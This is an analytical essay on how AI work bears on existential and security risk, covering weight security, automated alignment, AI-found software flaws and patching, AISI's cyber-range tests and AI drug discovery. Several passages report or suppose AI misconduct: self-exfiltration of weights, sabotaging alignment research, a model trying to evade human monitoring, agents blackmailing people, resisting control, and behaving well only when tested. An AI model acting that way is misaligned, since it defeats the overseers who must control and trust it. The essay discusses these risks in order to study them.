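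Security measures that protect an AI model's weights from outsiders also guard against the model itself. Shah and colleagues consider the possibility that a misaligned AI could copy its own weights out of the company, perhaps with help from a criminal, and tools for scanning networks would make this easier. Protecting the weights therefore counts as existential-safety work if the model is dangerous enough. It achieves much less if another developer leaves an equally capable model unprotected, because an attacker can use that one instead.

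**Watching wastewater** means testing sewage for the genetic material of viruses and bacteria, which can reveal an outbreak before many people have seen a doctor. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in August 2026 that it was supporting efforts to detect emerging biological threats. Such monitoring comes late, after someone has made and released a pathogen, and it saves lives only if health authorities respond to the warning.

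Whether a disease-monitoring network counts as existential-safety work depends partly on its design. Critch and Krueger call a group of people or machines an "existential safety system" if it exists mainly to protect the public at a scale relevant to existential risk, and they think some government agencies might already qualify. A network that tests only for influenza and polio is ordinary public health and could miss an engineered pathogen. One that looks for any unfamiliar genetic sequence that is becoming more common could detect such a pathogen. It would also help against natural outbreaks, so its builders might not think of it as existential-safety work even though it reduces existential risk.

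**Automating alignment research**, by contrast, is clearly meant to lower existential risk, but its effect is uncertain. AI systems would design and run the experiments that show how to align their successors. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up tasks such as writing code for experiments and building datasets. But research on making AI more capable needs these tasks just as much, so both kinds of research are likely to speed up at about the same rate. In that case alignment would not catch up with capability, and people would have less time to notice problems.

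Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improved the models' behaviour and made the first AI assistants useful enough to sell.

A misaligned AI could also sabotage the research it is given. DeepMind's first line of defence is good training, which aims to produce an AI that honestly tries to align the next one. If training fails, the second line, monitoring and access controls, may still stop the AI from doing severe harm. But these controls can't make the AI try its best, and people may struggle to tell when a novel research result looks right but is wrong. Automated alignment research therefore works best when researchers have already solved a good part of the alignment problem.

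People are still closely involved. Fortune (2026) reports that, at OpenAI, more than half of the successful research tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company's researchers also hand over very little of their high-level planning to agents. This involvement gives them some chance to spot sabotage, although an intervention may only mean that an agent got stuck and needed help.

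### The OpenAI Foundation's case for resilience

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation set out a programme that groups several of these activities under the name "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to the foundation in March to lead this work, wrote the programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* uses the term for everything a society needs to limit the risks of AI and get the most from its benefits, and names four areas for the first grants.

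Bio-resilience covers preventing, detecting and defending against engineered pandemics. Zaremba prefers methods that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Bio-resilience blocks the same misuse path as wastewater monitoring, but at more points. Cyber-resilience is closest to securing a hospital, because he wants to focus on important organisations that can't afford strong defences. He also mentions preparing for new security problems that AGI will bring, which could bring the work closer to existential safety.

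AI model safety is the area that most clearly belongs to existential-safety work. Zaremba describes models that might deceive people or pursue goals their designers never gave them, and he wants to "solidify humanity's control" over them. The money is meant to fund independent bodies that test models, public systems for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment research. In March, Taylor had already listed new industry standards among the aims.

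The remaining area, AI's impact on young people, doesn't block any path to existential catastrophe. The research does aim to influence AI developers, since Zaremba hopes it will lead to design principles for all AI products, but that isn't enough for it to count as existential-safety work. Better evidence on how chatbots affect children's learning and friendships would still be valuable.

The OpenAI Foundation's structure follows the table fairly closely. Alzheimer's research and crop forecasts, the two activities that address no risk path, belong to separate programmes for life sciences and civil society. The foundation describes its purpose as both solving hard problems with AI and preparing for the challenges that advanced AI brings. Its resilience work mostly serves the second purpose, but it ranges from controlling a superhuman AI to studying how teenagers use a chatbot.

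### Can society handle AI as it handled fire?

Zaremba groups these areas together on historical grounds. Fire warmed people and cooked their food, but it also burned down their cities. Societies gradually made it safer with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire brigades and building codes. Electricity followed the same course. After Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting part of Manhattan in 1882, faulty wiring started fires and electrocuted workers and passers-by, and some cities debated giving up electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a national electrical code made it safe enough for a child to switch on a lamp.

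He put the point more sharply in an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, saying that "there is no way to align fire," that the same was true of electricity, and that people needed to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took the word "resilience" to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and that society has to withstand it.

Zaremba made the remark just after saying, correctly, that even the safest possible models would not solve the problem of lost jobs, so it would be unfair to read it as a dismissal of alignment. In his essay, he writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now thinks alignment is only one part of the problem, but he calls it critical and central to the work. He also admits one large difference between AI and its predecessors: societies had millennia to learn to live with fire and decades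 for electricity, but may have only years for AI.

The comparison works well for accidents. An AI that overloads a power line because it lacks information is much like a badly wired house, since neither is trying to cause damage. Inspections, standards and automatic cut-offs should help with both. The comparison also works for much misuse. Cities deal with arsonists through fire-resistant buildings as well as police. Patched software and clean indoor air similarly limit what an attacker can achieve, whichever AI model the attacker used.

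Fire also differs from AI in having no goals. It won't look for the one building without sprinklers, wait until the fire brigade is busy elsewhere or persuade a guard to open a door. Because fire has no goals to align, cities' success in managing it is very little evidence about whether people can manage AI without aligning it.

Some AI systems already behave in ways that a fire could not. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders* reports that OpenAI said its new model, Astra, can at times try to evade human monitoring. Pachocki considers Astra much better aligned than its predecessor, but he expects some future AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get help. In his Atari example, Karnofsky described how an AI trained to maximise its reward might come to resist human control. Christiano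 thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

The methods that made electricity safe are also less reliable for an AI with goals. A testing laboratory can overload a sample toaster and learn how others will behave in people's kitchens, because a toaster can't detect that it is being tested. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that an AI able to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Building codes improved because people investigated each fire and changed the rules before the next one. That would not work for an AI that nobody could stop, because it might leave no one alive to change the rules.

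Resilience would still help somewhat against a misaligned AI. Such a system would probably break into computers through the same flaws that human hackers use, so repairing them would leave it fewer ways in. Shah and colleagues take their second line of defence from computer security, and treat the AI much as a company would treat an employee it could not trust. Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur, because an agent trained to do harm may go further than the person who trained it intended.

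But he also thinks that defenders will need powerful AI of their own to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act, and that this AI will have to be aligned.

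## Does AI make computer systems safer?

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and an attacker with a similar AI may find it too. Whether AI makes computers safer therefore depends on how many repairs reach the machines that need them, and on what attackers accomplish in the meantime.

### From discovery to installation

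After someone discovers a possible flaw, a second person usually reproduces it to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. The finder then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch. Finders normally keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw.

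DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest to see how much of this work AI could do without people. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the final, in which seven teams entered automated systems that searched real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the programs. Together the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The teams spent about $152 per competition task, including failed attempts.

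Because the organisers planted the flaws, they could count how many the systems missed, which is impossible with ordinary software. But the total of 54 combines the work of seven systems, and any one of them alone would probably find fewer. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than ones that have survived years of review. However, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, credits the teams with technical advances but also describes limitations that researchers have yet to overcome. DARPA then offered prizes for using the systems on important software already in service, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

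The contest covered the work only up to writing a patch. In real use, maintainers then have to decide whether to trust a patch that a machine wrote, and users have to install it.

### Giving defenders a head start

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws, so some developers have let defenders use their strongest models first. Anthropic began one such programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

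Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Mozilla's case is close to ideal. The company controls the code, so it did not need anyone else to accept a repair. It also searched the new version before releasing it, as Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) notes, so people who installed that version never had those flaws. Companies repairing their own code with a weaker, publicly available Claude model also moved quickly, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

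Open-source software is harder because the maintainers are often volunteers, and they may get reports from many strangers at once. Anthropic has searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a count for each step. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| AI found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
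| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Not every row is a subset of the one before it, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. These reports may include false alarms.

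By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported. Anthropic said that month that the number was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which adds up to a very long time for a volunteer who has dozens of them.

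The total has grown slowly since. Anthropic counted 421 patches in early September and 208 more over the next two months. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November. They may well finish sooner, since Anthropic sent many of those reports only recently and some won't need a patch. But AI will also keep finding more flaws.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, doubts even the count of 629 fixed flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with one entry per finding. Until the disclosure period ends, it posts only a hash, a code computed from the finding's text that lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not changed the text. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when Anthropic's headline figure was 421. By November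 the ledger showed 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The withheld details may explain some of the gap. Depending on which count is right, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws.

Garrity also questions Anthropic's statement that 94% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, because more than a quarter of the ledger's entries are duplicates or withdrawn. Both figures can be correct, since Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Garrity's objection matters more for estimating how much safer the software became, because reporting a known flaw again adds no protection.

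The ledger also suggests that Claude overstates the problems it finds. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

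Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. That is a fair complaint about a company reporting on its own product, although publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells information about which flaws matter most. Anthropic agrees with its critics on the main point, though, saying that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and patch flaws, because finding them has become much easier.

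Other developers restrict access in similar ways. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of one of its models adapted for security work, only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Google reserves the unguarded version of Gemini 4 Argon for defenders it trusts. OpenAI also has a system called Aardvark that searches code and proposes patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that Aardvark has found new flaws in open-source projects. Google's Big Sleep, a set of AI agents, has found many previously unknown flaws in such projects, as an executive of the software company GitLab writes in TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*.

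A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws before attackers catch up. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the recent gap also applied to Claude Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a comparable model between August and November 2026, when most of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability, so the head start could be longer. Even so, maintainers' delay in patching flaws is already as long as the estimated head start.

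Restricting a model also requires somebody to choose who gets it. Large software companies were an obvious choice because their repairs protect everyone who uses their products. A small hospital benefits from these repairs even without access to the model, but it gets no help with its own settings, its old equipment or the program that a former employee wrote for it.

### Why a released patch may not protect anyone

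Software companies now release security fixes faster. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. The November fixes brought its total for the year to over 5,100. Oracle moved from quarterly security updates to monthly ones. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished testing them.

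Each of these patches creates work for the administrators who have to test and install it, as an October edition of the same Hackaday column notes with sympathy. They test because patches sometimes break things. In April 2026, a Microsoft security update could make some of the servers that control access to company networks restart endlessly, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix. In a hospital, a failure like this could prevent doctors from opening patients' records, and one such experience would give any hospital a good reason to wait before installing the next patch.

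Administrators also get less help deciding which fixes to install first. The US standards agency NIST used to analyze most newly listed flaws, and it analyzed more than 42,000 in 2025. It could not keep up with the increase in 2026, and now prioritizes flaws that attackers are already using or that affect government and critical software.

In the limiting-step formula, AI has made the early steps very fast but has so far done much less for the last one. Waiting to install a patch has also become more dangerous. Attackers can learn from a patch what its maker changed, and in November Help Net Security reported that Google's researchers had found at least one hacking operation in which AI builds attacks from new patches by itself. A hospital that takes weeks to test a patch may now be less safe during those weeks than it was before the patch came out.

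An AI that only finds flaws can therefore leave organisations that are slow to patch worse off for a while, even if its developer gives it only to defenders. Patching is still reasonable, since the flaws existed before the patches.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The offence-defence balance is how far a technology favours attackers over defenders, given the resources each needs. Military planners, for example, often assume that an invading army must be three times as large as the defending army. Many experts, though not all, think attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine published arguments for each side and asked how AI would affect each argument.

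Some arguments favor defenders, who design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and can recover from an attack. Others favor attackers, who choose whom to strike and when, and don't have to keep anything running. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. He expects AI to strengthen some of the arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

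Simple arithmetic shows how two of the arguments can both be true, although they appear to contradict each other. One is that attackers need only one success, and the other is that they must get past every defence.

Suppose a hospital's network has n unrepaired flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and that the attacker has a chance q of finding and using each one. Then:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − q)^n

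With 100 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each, the attacker gets in 63% of the time. If AI raises the chance for each flaw to 5% and the hospital repairs nothing, the attacker gets in 99% of the time. To offset this fivefold increase, the hospital would have to remove 80 of the 100 flaws, which would bring the figure back to about 64%. These numbers are invented, and real flaws are neither independent nor equally useful to an attacker, but the example shows why repairing one reported flaw in eight may be too little.

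However, attackers rarely want only to get in. Suppose that reaching the patients' records takes five more steps, and that the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one unnoticed. The chance of completing all five unnoticed is 0.8^5, or 33%. If better monitoring cut the chance at each step to 60%, it would fall to 8%. A modest improvement in monitoring helps a great deal here because the attacker has to go unnoticed at every step.

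AI can supply some of that monitoring. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists threat detection among the ways AI could help defenders. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Large banks can pay staff to act on such warnings at any hour. Lohn points out that small organisations can't afford big security teams or the most skilled staff, so a warning that arrives overnight may go unread until somebody comes to work.

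Defenders might solve that problem by letting AI respond on its own, but they have good reasons to hesitate. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained some of them in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake: attackers face technical problems, while defenders face political ones.

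An AI that tries thousands of attacks can tell immediately when one succeeds. Defenders get no such signal, because a network with no apparent intrusions may be secure or may not have met a good attacker yet. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender who installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong connection can shut down the business, and company directors would see little difference between that and an attack that did the same. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's conclusion that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

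This is the strongest argument that AI favours attackers, because better AI alone does not solve the problem. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but a hospital would still need evidence of that before letting the model change systems that patients depend on. Chismon suggests that organisations judge each kind of automated action by its reach, impact, importance, predictability and reversibility. Summarising reports for human analysts is a safe place to start. Researchers would need to show that riskier actions are safe, for example by using AI to prove that a company knows every route its customers use to connect before anyone closes one.

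The argument is much weaker for software that nobody is using yet. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon recognises that defenders already search for flaws as attackers do, and can do so without much risk by testing programs before they go live. A developer can let AI attack an unreleased program because a crash wouldn't affect any users.

The best argument for defenders is that they control the software, so attackers can use only the flaws that developers leave in it. If AI removed most flaws before release, as Mozilla tried to do with Firefox, attackers could have equally good AI and still find little to use. Stenberg's experience with cURL may be an early sign of this. He complained about wasted time, but in the reports he had analysed so far, a powerful model had found only minor flaws in a program he has maintained carefully for years.

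The arguments that AI favors attackers therefore apply most strongly to the systems people use today, while the best argument that it favors defenders is mainly about software that hasn't been released yet. The US National Academies likewise expected in 2026 that attackers would gain first and defenders possibly later. Anthropic agrees about the order and warns of new risks during the period when AI finds flaws quickly but people patch them slowly. Nobody has shown how long that period will last. Programmers also keep writing new software, increasingly with AI, and if the new code contains many flaws, defenders may never catch up.

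### Have attacks increased?

If AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, attacks should already be rising. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Figures from November fit that finding. By the middle of that month, the CVE list had gained roughly 95,000 entries in 2026. CISA, the American government's cyber agency, had added only about 200 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to use, or about one for every 475 new CVE entries. In October, Hackaday reported that only 26 of Microsoft's flaws had been added to CISA's list that year.

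One explanation is that attackers already had enough flaws to exploit. Many organisations leave old flaws unrepaired for years, so a criminal gang may be limited mainly by the time it takes to break in and collect a ransom. A thousand new flaws would then make little difference to it. Another explanation is that attackers have not yet fully adopted the newest tools. CISA's list also omits attacks that nobody has noticed and thefts that rely on deceiving people instead of exploiting a flaw.

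If attackers would have used only one in several hundred of the flaws that AI finds, most repairs prevent no break-ins, and the benefit is much smaller than one might expect from the thousands of flaws found. Repairing many flaws is still sensible, because nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will choose. But the benefit should be measured by the number of break-ins prevented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that number.

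Some recent attacks have been serious. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

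The largest loss was at Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, where thieves stole more than $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 after taking control of one of the company's AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview* (2026) reports that the company froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and replenished 98% of the affected assets. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group, that North Korea denies the accusation, and that Binance says it is repaying every customer who lost money.

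Binance also said that it had stopped 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspected came from North Korea, but the one it failed to stop may have been the largest theft in history. The company's AI tool added to the problem because a thief can misuse a program that acts on many systems for an employee. Binance responded by expanding its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. That may be the right decision, but the new systems will also need protection.

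These cases show that AI can play a part in very damaging attacks, but a few dramatic cases do not show that attacks have become more common. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, still described an "unprecedented rise" in incidents as a real prospect for the coming months.

In the same report, the NCSC thinks it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as power stations, airports and hospitals. It considers China the state best placed to use AI against such targets, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Horne does not expect new kinds of attack. He blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", which have left weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on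 a much larger scale. In June, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported a similar NCSC judgement that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

If the NCSC is right, finding more flaws is not the most urgent task. Defenders already know about the flaws in these old machines, which remain because replacing the machines costs money and, in some cases, because their makers no longer issue patches.

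### What the newest models can do to a well-defended network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no way in left on purpose, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it.

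On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models worked without human help and did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

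The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff, human or AI, watched for intruders and responded. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most company networks today, the network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

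The lack of defenders matters most for the offence-defence balance. In the earlier arithmetic, an attacker who must complete five steps unnoticed has a real chance of failing at each one. Zero Energy had no defenders to notice an attack, so it measured only how well the models could find a way through. Peter Haigh of the NCSC therefore warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team.

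But not all the conditions made the test easier than real life. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Plenty of organisations have nobody watching their networks at night either. AISI calls its result a floor, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. The test is therefore strong evidence that the best models can defeat good technical protection that nobody is supervising, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat a bank with an alert security team.

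The safeguards on these models are a real obstacle for criminals, but perhaps not for long. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that models with similar abilities could be available for anyone to download in 2027, and users could then remove any safeguards.

Defenders could also use this result. For a few hundred dollars, a company could have AI attack a copy of its network to find weaknesses, where it would once have had to hire specialists for weeks. It would then have to repair what it found. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. He says none of this advice is new, and many organisations have not followed it.

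### Is cyber defence a step toward positively transformative AI?

The argument that cyber defence is such a step assumes that AI brings benefits people would otherwise get later or not at all. This is true of some repairs. Without AI, Mozilla would probably not have found 271 flaws before releasing one version of its browser. The argument is weaker where other people would soon have found the same flaw. At least 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger already had a patch before Anthropic reported them, and the developers of OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to distant computers, say that researchers keep independently finding flaws that AI tools had already identified.

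When two defenders independently find the same flaw within weeks of each other, each project deserves less credit for finding it, but fixing it is more urgent because an attacker could probably find it too.

The premise that the benefits outweigh the harms is harder to judge. By the autumn of 2026, software had received a record number of patches, and nobody had measured a comparable rise in attacks. This is encouraging, but a patch does not necessarily prevent an attack. The Zero Energy results and the NCSC's forecast suggest that the harms could grow quickly over the next two years. It is reasonable to believe that AI will eventually make software much safer, but that hospitals and small companies will be less safe before then. The later improvement would do little for patients whose operations are cancelled in the meantime.

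The benefit of using AI for defence is clearer than AI's overall effect on security. AI-assisted attacks will happen whether or not defenders use AI, and a hospital that declined to use it would face the same attackers with fewer of its security flaws fixed. So the case for using AI in defence is strong even if AI favours attackers overall, and people who doubt that AI has made the world safer can still support Project Glasswing.

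Cyber defence would be only a small part of the total benefit from a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, because it mostly prevents harm. This work is also evidence about whether AI could bring about such a change. The evidence is encouraging about AI's ability to find and repair flaws, but less encouraging about how quickly society can use what AI produces. Volunteers and hospital administrators could not keep up even with free repairs to software they already use, which is a reason for caution about hopes that AI will soon transform medicine or government.

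The best case for cyber defence is that it makes later benefits possible. Hospitals will not trust AI with treatment, and power companies will not let it run a grid, if thieves can easily take control of it, as they did at Binance. Defensive work makes those uses more likely only if it lasts, so the choice of what to fund matters a great deal. Another tool for finding flaws would add to a backlog of unfixed flaws that maintainers can't clear. Paying maintainers, testing patches automatically and checking software before its release would do more. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the British government has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across the country. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield"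 for Defense* adds that the NCSC expects significant difficulties in building it.

Even a successful programme would not take full effect until old equipment was replaced. Some connected devices stay in service for 20 years, so an insecure one that a hospital installs this winter could still be on its network in 2046.

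## What can AI do against disease and pandemics?

Medicine has a backlog much like the one in software repair. AI can suggest new drugs faster than doctors can test them.

People who hope AI will defeat disease usually want it to cure illnesses such as cancer and Alzheimer's and to prevent pandemics. Cures would spare a huge number of people great suffering, but neither cancer nor Alzheimer's could wipe out humanity, as an engineered pandemic conceivably could.

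### How AI shortens the search for a drug

Drug development usually begins with a target, typically a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it seems safe enough to give to people. Human trials follow in three phases, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, the process can cost as much as $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. The typical trial sizes in this table are FDA figures, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

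| Step | What researchers need to know | AI's effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Would acting on this protein help patients? | Some new targets, few of them tested in patients |
| Designing a molecule | Which molecule acts on the target? | Much faster at some companies |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | More drugs pass |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred) | Does it seem to work? | About as many drugs fail as before |
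| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000) | Does it work better than the alternative? | Too few results to say |

AI has saved the most time before the first human trial. Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule for that target. Insilico's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a molecule worth preparing for human trials. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports that Insilico's 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Insilico made that comparison itself, and even if it is right, AI saved one to three years of a process that can last 15.

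### Which AI-designed drugs have worked in patients?

The strongest results so far are for zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes inflamed, scaly skin. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026), and tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 adults. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 71.4% of patients on zasocitinib in the smaller trial had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32.1% on an older pill, apremilast, and 10.7% on a placebo. The larger trial had very similar results.

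Zasocitinib then beat a newer rival, deucravacitinib, in a trial of 606 patients that Farheen describes in *Takeda Reports Phase 3 Win for Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. More than 35% of the patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda says this was over 2.5 times the rate for deucravacitinib, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

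AI's contribution is less clear. BioSpace says the drug was designed with AI, but AIAIAI.FYI points out that Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AI also didn't have to find a new target, since deucravacitinib already acted on the same protein. Computers seem to have helped chemists make a better molecule for a known target. That is valuable to patients but weak evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

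Insilico's lung drug, now called rentosertib, is a better test of that ability because AI also chose its target. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) describes a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the most effective dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

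This is encouraging because the disease normally keeps getting worse. But the trial mainly tested safety, and it split its 71 patients among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. A phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026, and Heffernan reports that its main results are not due before October 2029.

Whether the FDA has approved an AI-designed drug depends on what counts as one. AIAIAI.FYI says that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval as of October 2026. But in September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a drug for bile duct cancer, and the company that discovered it used machine learning alongside laboratory experiments. Tumours responded in 46% of the 116 patients in its trial, which had no comparison group.

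Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, got no further than an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Most drugs fail with or without AI, so these cases mean little on their own, and pass rates for whole groups of drugs are more informative.

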